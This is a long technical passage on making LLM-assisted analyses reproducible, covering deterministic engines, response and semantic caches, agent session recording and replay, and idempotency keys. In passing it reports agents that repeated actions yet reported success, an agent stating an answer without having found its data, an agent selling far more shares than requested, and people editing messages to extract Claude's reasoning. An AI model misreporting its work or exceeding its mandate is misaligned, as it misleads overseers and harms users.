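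Turning off cache reuse between turns avoids the problem, but the server must then process the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of ten turns adds 1,000 tokens, a server that reuses the cache processes 10,000 tokens in total. Without reuse, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000.

| System | Reuse of earlier turns |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Yes with FlashAttention-3 and Triton, no with FlashInfer |
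| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Yes, but exact only on some models |
| LLM-42 | No |
| CoRun | Its proof assumes that the server reads a given prompt in the same shape every time, which a partly cached prompt would break |
| BlockLock | Left to future work |
| Detent | Yes |
| Vosti | Yes |

The entry for SGLang comes from SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. If the operator doesn't choose an attention library, the engine picks one according to the GPU, so the choice is easy to overlook. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, SGLang may pick FlashInfer. An operator who expects people to go back to earlier turns should therefore set the library explicitly.

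### What identical output does not guarantee

All of these systems repeat a reply only when the whole input is the same. The analyst can type the first request again in a new chat and get the same chart back. A reworded request may produce a line chart instead of the original bar chart, though that reply is just as repeatable.

The guarantee also ends when the model, the hardware or the software version changes, or when someone retunes the server for speed. Xin and colleagues found that Detent produced the same text for the mathematics problems at the two heavier loads, where its chosen constants happened to give identical arithmetic. The text could differ at the lightest load, where Detent used other constants. An operator who wants to rerun this year's reports next year should keep the tuned values along with the model and software versions, and a machine of the same type.

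An engine can also be wrong in the same way every time. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zero for every logit, which meets their definition. In the March example, 6% of runs ignored refunds and returned 950. If the analyst fixes a seed that leads to 950, every later run will return 950. Ten matching runs with that seed therefore provide only as much evidence about the request as one run, and the analyst has to vary the seed to find out that most runs return 920.

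## Storing code and replies instead of asking again

A deterministic engine repeats a reply by computing it again, so it needs the same model, software and type of machine every time. Saving the model's output removes that need. If the model wrote a program, as it did for the analyst's chart, anyone can run the program again. If it instead made a judgement, such as whether a customer review is positive, software can store the reply and return it when the same request comes up.

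### Keeping the model out of the calculation

*Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026) uses the term "data path" for the steps that turn input data into reported results. A model is off that path if someone could repeat the whole analysis without calling it. The paper compares two instructions for filtering a file of genetic sequences by length. The first tells the model to copy out every sequence that is long enough, so repeating the work requires the same model. The second tells the model to write a filtering script without reading the file, and anyone can run that script later.

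Messier work can often move into code too. A model can clean up a spreadsheet column containing "male", "M" and "male (from freezer 3)" more easily than a program can. Dunn and colleagues suggest having the model find the formatting problems and write the corrections as code, which a person can check before applying it. The drawback is that new data may contain a spelling the code has no rule for. A model would probably handle it, but the program should stop at an unknown value instead of passing it through.

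### Building an analysis once

In Dahl (2026), *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows*, a harness, the software that connects models to tools and data, turns a conversation into a fixed procedure. Dahl's main aim was privacy, because the design lets a hosted model help build an analysis without seeing any records. It also makes the analysis repeatable:

1. One model turns the user's request into a written task with named inputs, such as a date range.
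2. A second model tries out database queries and other tool calls on an empty copy of the database, which has the right tables and columns but no rows.
3. When that model has chosen the outputs, the harness keeps only the calls they depend on. If R is the set of calls that produce the outputs, the harness keeps K = R ∪ ancestors(R), where the ancestors are all the calls whose results feed into R, directly or through other calls.
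4. The harness runs the kept calls in a fixed order on the real data, including the final report, without calling a model.

Dahl tested this on his own chess games. The second model made 14 calls to export his fast games as Black. Three failed, and one produced a result the model never used. The harness kept the other ten, which gave a table of 3,064 rows and 15 columns.

Dahl calls running the procedure again with the same inputs an exact replay, and running it with different inputs a parameterized replay. Both redo the calculation, so neither is a replay in the sense used here, which means reusing stored replies. In one parameterized run, Dahl moved the start date forward a year and asked for the first four moves of each game instead of ten, counting each player's move separately. The same ten calls gave 1,158 rows and nine columns.

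A third model handles small edits. It has no tools, and its instructions are to change as little as possible. When Dahl asked it to remove the quotation marks around the moves, it changed one call and left the other nine unchanged. The harness doesn't enforce that instruction, so a user still has to compare the old and new procedures.

A fixed procedure also repeats choices that may not suit the next use. This one replaces opponents' names with numbers, in the order they appear in the selected games, so "opponent_001" in the shorter export may be a different person from "opponent_001" in the full one. Testing on an empty database can also miss mistakes. A query that would count some games twice, because it matches games to positions wrongly, still returns a well-formed empty table.

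The evidence comes from two analyses of one person's games. Dahl did not compare the harness with simply asking a model for a script. A script can also be rerun without a model, and it may be enough for the analyst's monthly report.

### Hidden state in notebooks

Analysts often keep generated code in a notebook, a document that mixes blocks of code, called cells, with their output. Users can run the cells in any order, and all the cells share one memory, so the output can depend on steps that don't appear in the document. Suppose one cell divides the revenue column by 1,000 so that the chart shows thousands. If the analyst runs that cell twice, the chart shows revenue divided by a million, even though the code hasn't changed.

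*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Pimentel and colleagues ran notebooks from a collection of 1.4 million on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that only 4% gave identical results. FlowBook is an extension for Jupyter, a widely used notebook program, that prevents one cause of such failures. It records which variables and table columns each cell reads and writes. Every cell has to follow four rules, which use R_i for what cell i reads, W_i for what it writes, and n for the number of cells.

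| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_i ∩ W_i = ∅ | The cell doesn't overwrite anything it reads |
| R_i ⊆ W_1 ∪ … ∪ W_(i−1) | Cells above it have written everything it reads |
| R_i ∩ (W_(i+1) ∪ … ∪ W_n) = ∅ | No cell below it writes anything it reads |
| W_i ∩ (R_1 ∪ … ∪ R_(i−1)) = ∅ | It doesn't overwrite anything that cells above it read |

The cell that divides revenue breaks the first rule. FlowBook would block it, restore the memory and report the problem. If the cell writes to a new column called revenue_thousands instead, the analyst can run it any number of times with the same result. If the analyst later edits and runs that cell, FlowBook marks the chart as stale, because the chart reads the new column. Once no cell is stale, the output on the page matches what the cells would produce if run from top to bottom. Freund and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of this guarantee.

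The researchers tested FlowBook on 61 popular notebooks from the data science site Kaggle. It flagged 203 of the 999 cells, in 48 of the notebooks. To see whether the warnings mattered, they reran each flagged cell, along with either the cells below it or an earlier cell that had read a value the flagged cell overwrote.

| Effect of running cells again | Flagged cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible output changed | 126 | 62% |
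| Only data in memory changed | 43 | 21% |
| The cell wrote the same values again | 23 | 11% |
| None (false positive) | 11 | 5% |

The 62% is a minimum, because running the cells in other orders might have exposed more changes. FlowBook added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell, too little to notice. An AI coding agent repaired all 203 cells, but seven notebooks needed a second attempt after checks rejected the first. All the notebooks came from machine-learning competitions, so the rates may differ in other kinds of work.

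FlowBook requires only that the output match one possible run from top to bottom. A cell that draws random numbers can therefore satisfy every rule and still give a different result tomorrow. The rules also don't cover changes in the data or software from one day to the next.

### Fixing what the program depends on

The analyst's saved program will return the same December total only if everything it uses stays the same.

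| What can change | Example | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Somebody enters a late refund for December | Save a copy of the records with the program |
| Row order | Two records tie, and the database returns them in a different order | Sort on a column with no repeated values |
| Libraries | An update changes a default setting | Record exact versions, or save the whole environment |
| Random draws | The program estimates a margin of error from random samples | Set a seed inside the program |
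| Date | "The last twelve months" moves forward | Pass the date in as an input |

This seed controls the program's own calculations and is separate from the seed a model uses to pick tokens. The library version should also be fixed, because an update can change the random numbers the same seed produces.

Freund and colleagues ran into the library problem themselves. Even with the same code and data, several table operations in the Kaggle notebooks would have behaved incorrectly with copy-on-write, a pandas setting that affects whether changing one table can alter another. Kaggle's environment had the setting off by default, but FlowBook relies on it, so the researchers had to correct the operations first.

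Software also becomes harder to run as it ages. Dunn and colleagues cite an attempt to install 98 published biology tools by following each tool's instructions; 28% could not be installed. They recommend containers, which package a program with its libraries and most of the operating system, so that someone can run it years later on another computer. A container doesn't include the data unless somebody adds them.

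Because of the late refund, the December total in the saved copy of the data is now out of date. The analyst needs that copy to reproduce last year's report and the current records to state what December revenue was. Storing the date of the copy beside each figure shows which version of the data it came from.

### Prompt caches and response caches

Code can't replace the model in every step. Suppose the analyst also wants to label 99 customer reviews as positive or negative, as users could with Excel's withdrawn COPILOT function. No short program does this well, so the analyst needs to store the labels to get the same ones again.

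The word "cache" can mislead here, because model providers such as OpenAI usually advertise a prompt cache, which stores the computation done on a prompt, not the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, this cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price.

| | Prompt cache | Response cache |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Computation for the start of the prompt | The finished reply |
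| What has to match | The beginning of the request | The whole request |
| Does the model run? | Yes | No |
| Same reply next time? | Not guaranteed | Yes, while the stored reply exists |

Microsoft's *prompt caching* says that the prompt cache has "no impact on the output content". The cache is designed that way, but rounding can still change the reply, as it did in Verma's tests. The cache also has a short lifetime, so a request sent two minutes after the first may use it, while one sent ten minutes after may not.

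### What goes into a cache key

A response cache needs a way to recognise a request it has seen before. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, use a key of this form:

key = hash(prompt text, model identifier, input data, output schema)

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, like the fingerprints in *The Log is the Agent*. Changing one character gives a completely different code. A request whose key is already in the cache is called a hit, and any other request is a miss. On a miss, the software asks the model for a new reply.

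The table shows what happens if the analyst sends each of the 99 reviews in a separate request and then changes something.

| Change since the first run | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 99 hits |
| A corrected spelling in one review | One miss, 98 hits |
| An extra space at the end of the prompt | 99 misses |
| A third label, "mixed", in the output schema | 99 misses |
| A newer dated model name | 99 misses |
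| The provider points an alias at a newer model | 99 hits, with the old model's labels |
| A new temperature that the key leaves out | 99 hits, with labels from the old temperature |

Sending a separate request for each item costs more than sending one request for the whole column, as in Excel, but changing one item then affects only that item's result.

The errors in the last two rows are more serious because the software gives no sign that anything has changed. Anything that can affect the reply should be in the key. Balaji and colleagues left out the temperature and seed because their interface to the model did not let them set either. A developer who can set them should include them, along with the system prompt and any tool definitions. Writing the fields in a fixed order before hashing also helps, since reordering a schema's fields would otherwise change its key.

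### A miss in the middle of a chain

Suppose the analyst's review summary has four steps. The model labels the reviews, groups the complaints into themes, writes a paragraph on each theme, and combines the paragraphs into a summary. Each reply is part of the next step's input, so it is also part of that step's key.

If the analyst rewords the prompt for the second step, the first step still uses its stored reply, but the second has to call the model again. The third and fourth steps can use their stored replies if the model returns exactly the same themes. But if the new reply differs by even a comma, both later steps also call the model again, and the summary can change even though nobody edited its prompt. Losing a stored reply from the second step has the same effect without any edit.

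A schema between the steps makes this less likely. If the second step must choose themes from a fixed list and return them in alphabetical order, differences in wording can't reach the third step. The model may still choose a different theme, but the analyst can see the change and decide whether it is justified.

ForkSCOPE asks a model whether to merge two items, saves each decision to a file, and applies it with an ordinary script. A person can read the decisions and apply them again without calling the model.

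### ForkSCOPE with and without stored replies

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find the points, or forks, where analyses of the same question diverge. They applied it to 223 analyses of the football red-card question, 204 by AI agents from the study by Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. The software uses a model to extract the decisions from each analysis and group equivalent ones. One build took 2,273 model calls and cost $804.

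With the cache on, rerunning an unchanged stage returned byte-identical output. To see how much this depended on the stored replies, the researchers ran the grouping stage ten times with an empty cache on byte-identical inputs. The number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317, and the published figure is 317. The groupings agreed with one another at 0.62 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

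All 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses were the same in two complete builds with separate caches. Most of the variation was among forks that few analyses reached. A reader can therefore trust the main structure more than the total of 317, which could not have been learned from the cached output alone.

An audit of the cache found that the researchers had used model aliases. If the provider pointed an alias to a new version partway through the work, cached replies and new ones would come from different versions under the same name. The researchers now record the exact version with each call.

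The other leak came from a directory outside the project, which the software read to recover some details about each analysis. If the directory was missing, this step could fail without warning, and the final output could differ even with the same cached replies. Balaji and colleagues changed the software to stop with an error instead. A response cache preserves only the model's replies, so the data and files around them also need to be kept unchanged, as they would for any saved program.

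### Caches that match by meaning

A cache that uses an exact key misses whenever the wording changes, even if the question is the same. A semantic cache is meant to avoid this. It turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar earlier request. If the similarity is above a set threshold, it returns the earlier reply.

Similar questions can need different answers, so a stored reply to one may be wrong for another. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of asking how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one. They measured such errors on about 210,000 requests from two public collections, one of chatbot conversations and one of short search queries. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

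| Requests | Similarity threshold | Replies from the cache | Wrong replies, share of all requests | Wrong replies, share of cached replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Conversations | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Conversations | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

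Raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the use of the cache for conversations but left the share of wrong cached replies at about 7%. The true error rates are probably lower, because human readers who checked the labels for correct answers found them unreliable at high similarity.

A more cautious system called vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored reply. In these tests, it kept errors below 1% of requests but answered at most 3.6% of requests from the cache. Xin and Abouelseoud also tried having a small model check doubtful matches before the cache returned them. Without extra training, the model did worse than a simple threshold on the search queries, but after training on examples from the same collection, it beat the threshold at every setting they tested.

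A semantic cache also makes work harder to repeat because its reply depends on what other people have asked. As new requests arrive, the nearest match to the analyst's question can change, so the same words may return a different stored reply next week.

Stored replies also go out of date. *Local-Splitter* (2026), which tests ways to reduce the cost of coding agents, warns that an old answer about a piece of code can mislead once the code has changed. It limits this problem with a separate cache for each project and a short lifetime for each reply. An exact key avoids the problem if it includes the file's contents, but not if it includes only the question "what does this file do?"

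Another approach stores a small program that builds the reply. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), the cache had a hit rate of over 97%, with wrong hits on about 2%, in a test with 10,000 artificial requests where only details such as the product name and price varied. When the verbs varied too, the hit rate fell to 84% and the cache made more errors.

For figures, a structured cache key is safer than matching questions by similarity. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)*, notes that "total sales last quarter" and "average sales last quarter" score as similar in a semantic cache, but their answers can differ by a factor of two to ten. The paper's system turns each question into a list of what determines the number, including the measure, grouping, filters, and start and end dates.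 It hashes that list to make the key, so two questions share a reply only if every item matches. In 1,395 test queries, it answered 82% from the cache with no false hits, compared with 28% for a cache that matched the text of the query.

The weak point is the step where a language model turns a question into the list. On 63 deliberately ambiguous questions, the model got the list right 44% of the time. It interpreted "last month" correctly in only 2 of 12 cases when it didn't know the current date. It chose correctly between gross and net for words such as "revenue" in 11 of 15 cases. A wrong list can still be a valid key, in which case the cache returns the answer to a different question.

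The system refreshes entries for open periods, such as "the last 30 days", when new data arrive, and keeps entries for closed periods, such as the first quarter of 2024. Keeping them would fail in the analyst's case, because a late refund can change the figures for a month that has already ended. Adding the date of the data copy to each entry's key would prevent this.

### The first answer, right or wrong

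A response cache keeps whichever reply came first. Like a fixed seed, it can lock in an unusual answer, such as 950 for March, and the consistency may make that answer look more trustworthy than it is.

The system in *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which records an agent's first run of a routine task and repeats it without the model, has the same problem. The paper says that a poor but valid first run is "permanently encoded". Suppose the model gets a daily task right with probability 0.9. Over thirty days, separate runs are all correct about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), while a stored first run is correct on all thirty with probability 0.9. Both methods produce three wrong results on average, but a stored run is wrong either every day or never.

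Storing the result makes a careful check worthwhile, because one check covers all thirty days. The analyst can run the request ten times, compare the totals with the company's definition of revenue, and store a program or reply that matches it.

The choice should be based on the definition, because storing code also makes it easy to hide a selective search. Dunn and colleagues warn that someone can keep prompting until the model produces the result they want and then publish only that program, which will run perfectly for every reader. Publishing the number of attempts and the range of results would expose this.

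The stored version also needs occasional comparison with new replies. ForkSCOPE does this by rebuilding everything in a separate folder with an empty cache, so the new replies can't overwrite the old ones. Clearing the original cache instead would delete the replies behind earlier reports.

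## Recording and replaying a whole session

A response cache suits a chain whose steps are fixed in advance. An agent chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones, so a small difference near the start can lead it to call different tools, with different effects. To repeat such a session, or restart it from the middle, the software has to record everything the agent received from outside.

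### Why a session is harder to repeat than a reply

Suppose the analyst hands the March report to an agent, which completes it in eight steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What can differ on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads today's date to set the reporting period | The date |
| 2 | Reads the orders | Somebody has corrected an order |
| 3 | Reads the refunds | A late refund has arrived |
| 4 | Checks a random sample of records for errors | The sample |
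| 5 | Saves a cleaned table to the database | The table already exists |
| 6 | Writes and runs a program that totals revenue | The program may or may not subtract refunds |
| 7 | Draws the chart | The chart type and colours |
| 8 | Emails the report to the finance team | The team gets a second email |

A deterministic model would not solve this. The first three steps read data that can change, and steps 5 and 8 change the state that the next run starts from. Each result also becomes part of the model's input, so one late refund at step 3 gives every later step a different input. If the agent requests the orders and refunds at the same time, the results can arrive in either order, which also changes the input.

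Khatchadourian separates two ways of repeating an agent's work. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a difference may come from the model or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the model runs again but the tool results stay fixed, so a difference probably comes from the model. Replaying the model's recorded replies as well removes that source of variation, at least until the recording ends.

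Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the benefit of replay on 536 failed web tasks. When they reran a task from the start, the agents failed in the same way 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and let the agents continue from there, the agents failed in the same way 81% of the time. In most cases the replay covered only two or three recorded events. Replay's advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points when it covered at least nine events. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit suggested that it was wrong at least 3% of the time.

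### What to record

A boundary is any point where something unpredictable enters the session. The procedure is to find all the boundaries and put a recorder at each one:

1. List the boundaries, which are model replies, tool results, the clock, random numbers and the order in which parallel calls finish.
2. Save the starting state, including the files, the data and the software versions.
3. At each crossing, save the request, a hash of it, the reply and its position in the session.
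4. On replay, run the agent's ordinary code again. Whenever it reaches a boundary, hash the new request and compare it with the record at that position.
5. If they match, return the saved reply without calling the model or the tool. If they don't, stop and report the first difference.
6. Compare the replay with the original session, event by event.

The hash works as it does in a response cache, but a session recording also needs each request's position. An agent may ask "has the export finished?" twice and get "no" and then "yes". Both requests have the same hash, so the software cannot choose the right reply from the hash alone.

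*AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for recovering long agent sessions, gives a workable log format with one line per model or tool call. Each model call's line holds the messages, settings, tool definitions and reply. Each tool call's line holds the tool's name, arguments, result and any error.

### When a replay is exact

A replay reproduces the recorded session exactly only if the recorder covers every boundary and the code between boundaries is deterministic. *The Log is the Agent* turns the second condition into rules for developers. Their code must not read the clock, generate random numbers or create identifiers directly, because the runtime supplies recorded values for these. The code must also read and write only through the framework's tools, and must not depend on shared data that changes between runs. Code that breaks a rule works normally the first time, and the fault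 shows up only when a replay diverges.

It is easy to miss a source of variation when recording a session. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, replaced the model with a fixed script and saved 24 mid-session states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. They restored each state five times from a snapshot that matched the original byte for byte. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original session in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%.

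The snapshot had not saved the session's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started the sequence at the same wrong place and met the same wrong failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every copy matched the original. The final outcome was the same in all 24 states throughout, so a test of the ending alone would have missed the fault. Replays can all share the same error, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy, and step 6 has to compare them with the original session.

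Continuing live from the middle of a session also requires the outside world to be in the state it was in at that point. If the software replays step 5 of the report from the record, it returns the message "table saved" without saving a table. A live step 6 would then find no table, or an old one. *AgentRewind* deals with this by restoring files from a saved copy, but only the files it tracks.

Another way to rebuild the state is to repeat the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as time stamps. Of 94 sessions, 70 (74%) matched the record, and the rest failed because they printed values that changed from run to run. These sessions ran without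 network access, so replay may well fail more often for agents that use live services.

The log of a session can also be faulty. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed between runs and put empty lists where the tool results should have been, so nobody can replay those results. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the accuracy of the log as a separate question from whether runs agree. Privacy settings can also leave out data that a replay needs. If the recorder keeps only a hash of a customer's record, a replay can check that the record is unchanged but cannot return it.

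### What three designs promise

*The Log is the Agent* describes a runtime that keeps every event in one permanent log and rebuilds the agent's state from it. In strict mode, the runtime runs the agent's code again and compares each new event with the recorded one, so a strict replay with no mismatches proves that the log reproduces the session. Permissive mode, the default when loading a session, calls the model again for any changed request, so it can finish without an error even if the session no longer matches the log. For example, code that reads the clock directly passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one.

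*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system for testing repairs to the code around a model. In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded reply. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, and the others return their recorded replies. In one of the paper's six recorded incidents, an agent handling a request worth about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's faulty order and runs the order tool live, with a new spending limit, to see whether the tool blocks the sale.

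Replaying everything could not have tested that limit, because the tool would have returned its recorded result regardless of its code. On all six incidents, cut-point tests rejected the faulty code and accepted both the repaired code and harmless edits. Tests that replayed every boundary rejected all three.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. They caught 51. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and the other 31 changed only details that the tests don't check, such as a status label. None of the uncaught changes let the unsafe action through, but one recording tests only one input, so a tool that passes could still mishandle a different order.

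Recording took 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of an assumed model call of 300 milliseconds. The model replies in the six incidents were simulated, so the tests check the replay mechanism but not how well it works with a real provider. Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so it stops if a tool runs three times when the record has two, but two calls can swap places without an error. It does not yet record parallel tool calls.

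*NovaFabric* documents five replay modes. Three of them, including the "exact" mode, run nothing. "Mocked" mode runs the recorded command again with saved model and tool replies, and stops if a call has no saved reply or a saved reply goes unused. The experimental "intervention" mode lets a developer substitute replies. A substituted model reply reaches the running program, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved output and never reaches the agent.

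| Design and mode | From the record | Runs again | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Log is the Agent*, strict | Model and tool replies | The agent's code | The log reproduces the session |
| *The Log is the Agent*, permissive | Replies to unchanged requests | Changed requests | A new session that shares part of the old one |
| Chronicle, full | Every boundary | The code between boundaries | That code still works with the recorded replies |
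| Chronicle, cut-point | The boundaries the developer leaves fixed | The others, with new code | The new code handles this incident |
| NovaFabric, "forensic" | The whole session | Nothing | Somebody can inspect the record |
| NovaFabric, "mocked" | Model and tool replies | The recorded command | Every call had a saved reply, and the session used them all |

To return to an earlier result, the analyst needs strict, full or mocked replay. To try a change, the analyst needs permissive or cut-point replay, which gives a partly new result.

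### Continuing from step five

Suppose the agent's first report showed March revenue as 950 because the program at step 6 did not subtract refunds. Under the company's definition, the figure is 870. The analyst replays steps 1 to 5 from the record, restores the cleaned table, and adds the message "Subtract refunds from revenue". Steps 6 to 8 then run live with the email tool switched off, and the new report shows 870.

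The new ending shows that the agent can reach 870 from that point. The first five steps were identical, so they can't explain the difference. But at step 6 the model had a new message and also drew new tokens, so it might have subtracted the refunds without being told to.

The remedy is to run a placebo, which continues from the same point without the change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this method to score models that diagnose failed agents. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with the proposed one, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate:

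effect of the change = (successes with the change / k) − (successes without it / k)

Here k is the number of continuations of each kind. If all five of the analyst's continuations with the message return 870, and two of the five without it do, the estimated effect is 1 − 0.4, or 60 percentage points. If the message had no effect, a gap at least this big would still occur about one time in six by Fisher's exact test. With 20 continuations of each kind and the same rates, that probability falls below one in ten thousand.

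A single continuation is much easier to misread. If the agent reaches 870 in 40% of continuations anyway, a useless message tried once will appear to work 40% of the time. Someone who tries three useless messages, once each, has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of seeing at least one apparent repair. Replay makes the extra runs take fewer live steps, since 40 continuations from step 5 take 120, while 40 full reruns would take 320.

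Luan and colleagues measured how often a failed task succeeds by chance when rerun, which can be mistaken for a repair. They reran each of the 536 failed tasks up to three times with no guidance, and 6.9% of them succeeded. They also reran 54 successful sessions three times each, all at temperature zero, and 39 of them failed at least once. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In one rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but stated that it was based on general patterns, because they had never found the weather records.

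Agents that received criticism of their failed answers before starting again did no better than agents that were simply rerun. Luan and colleagues had more success when they replayed a session up to a suspicious step, added an instruction about the suspected fault and continued live. This repaired 20% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 4% when they intervened at a random step. However, they did not also continue from the same steps without the instruction, so some of these repairs may also have been due to chance.

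The choice of step matters because a live continuation regenerates everything after it. If the analyst had restarted from step 2, the model would have rewritten the program at step 6, and even an irrelevant change at step 2 could have seemed to fix the total. *Causal Agent Replay* proposes regenerating each step many times and looking for the latest step where this still changes the outcome. In the analyst's session that is step 6, because regenerating the chart at step 7 leaves the total at 950. So far the method has passed tests only on artificial examples whose cause was known in advance.

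Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for these runs. Shen and colleagues asked four strong models to name the first mistake in 47 failed coding sessions, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and after each step the models named. For 66% of the answers, the chance had not fallen. The measurements took 8 to 32 continuations at each point tested and averaged 331 per failed session, which is far more than is worthwhile for a monthly report.

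Even with careful measurement, the analyst has learned only that the message helps after these five steps, with this data. If the analyst puts the same sentence in the original request next month, the agent may take a different path before it reaches the total, so the new request needs its own repeated runs.

### Calls with no record

After the change, the agent may make a call it did not make the first time, such as a request for refunds by region, and no saved reply will exist for it. Khatchadourian points out that the experimenter therefore needs a rule for unmatched calls as well as a list of saved results.

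Stopping is the right rule for reproducing the session, because any other response would hide a difference. Trying a change requires running some calls live, and the danger depends on what those calls do. NovaFabric sorts tools into those that only read, those that write, those with effects outside the system, and those of unknown type. Each group needs its own permission to run live during a replay. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software, always count as unknown.

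With NovaFabric's permissive option, an unsupported kind of model call goes to the real provider and returns a new reply. The option records each mismatch, so users should check these records before calling the result a replay.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Restoring the agent's files does not unsend an email. Each time the analyst restarts the report from step 5 with all tools live, the finance team gets another message. Chawla and Koul therefore advise running destructive tools in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

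A crash causes a related problem if the machine fails after the agent sends the email but before the log records it. The log then doesn't show whether the finance team has the report. According to *L3M* (2026), which describes a log-based runtime for agents, a crash can always fall between an action and its record because they are separate operations.

The usual protection against repeating an action is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when software repeats a request. A service that supports these keys performs the action once and returns the original result for any repeat. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a simulated office where requests failed in various ways. When a service had finished the job but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before trying again and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request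 was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of cases.

Letting every tool accept a key cut the overall rate of repeated actions from 28% to 4%. Agents that had repeated an action reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, so an agent's summary is poor evidence that an action happened only once.

The key should not depend on the wording of the request. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a checkpoint tends to produce slightly different requests, which a service treats as new. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes deriving the key from an identifier for the task, which stays the same however the model phrases the call.

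A system can avoid repeating an action after a crash and still be unable to determine whether the action took place. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately interrupted agents' tool calls. A system with a full set of safeguards repeated none of 200 interrupted actions, while simpler systems repeated 117. When Xu switched off the safeguard that checks the outside system after a crash, still no action happened twice, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the system could not determine whether it had taken place.

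### Provider rules on stored reasoning

A full replay never contacts the model's provider, but a live continuation does, and the provider may reject part of the recorded session. Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted pieces called thinking blocks, which the developer's software sends back with the next request so the model can build on them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on its newest models a block is valid only if the system prompt, tool definitions and all earlier messages are unchanged.

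Anthropic has applied this rule to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 since the model's release in November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August. According to Anthropic's help article, also called *Preserved thinking*, the rule exists because people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its output had been editing earlier messages to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

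In the worked example, the analyst added a message after step 5 and changed nothing before it, so Fable 5.2 would accept the stored reasoning. If the analyst had instead corrected a refund in the result of step 3 and kept steps 4 and 5, the request would fail with an error. The developer can choose to have the affected reasoning blocks dropped, and the model then continues without them. The placebo runs should drop the same blocks, or the comparison will mix the effects of the correction and the missing reasoning.

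Fable 5.2's blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, such as another account in the same parent organisation. If a colleague with an unlinked account continues the analyst's session from a saved transcript, the request succeeds, but the model doesn't see the earlier reasoning. The same happens if the analyst switches the session from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 to compare them. The reply lists any blocks the service dropped, and the recorder should save that list, because two continuations with identical saved messages may have started from different reasoning.

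## Reporting results so that others can check them

Most readers of the analyst's revenue report will never open the session behind it. They see a chart and perhaps a note that an AI model helped make it. That note could be read as any of three claims, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | What a second person needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The stored files give the stated result | The program, the data, the software versions and any stored replies | Whether the result is typical, or right |
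| A rerun gives a similar result | The full request, the model version, the settings and the range to expect | Whether another model would agree |
| A different model or analyst would agree | The question and the data, without the first answer | Who is right if they disagree |

Some papers now state what kind of reproducibility they claim. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, treats its stored measurements as the reference for its numbers because the hosted models behind them change. Its code and protocol are the starting point for studying newer models. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) includes enough files to recalculate its tables and figures but not the raw prompts and replies, and it expressly does not claim exact replay. Readers can check its calculations but must trust its description of the model's replies.

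### Checking the stored files

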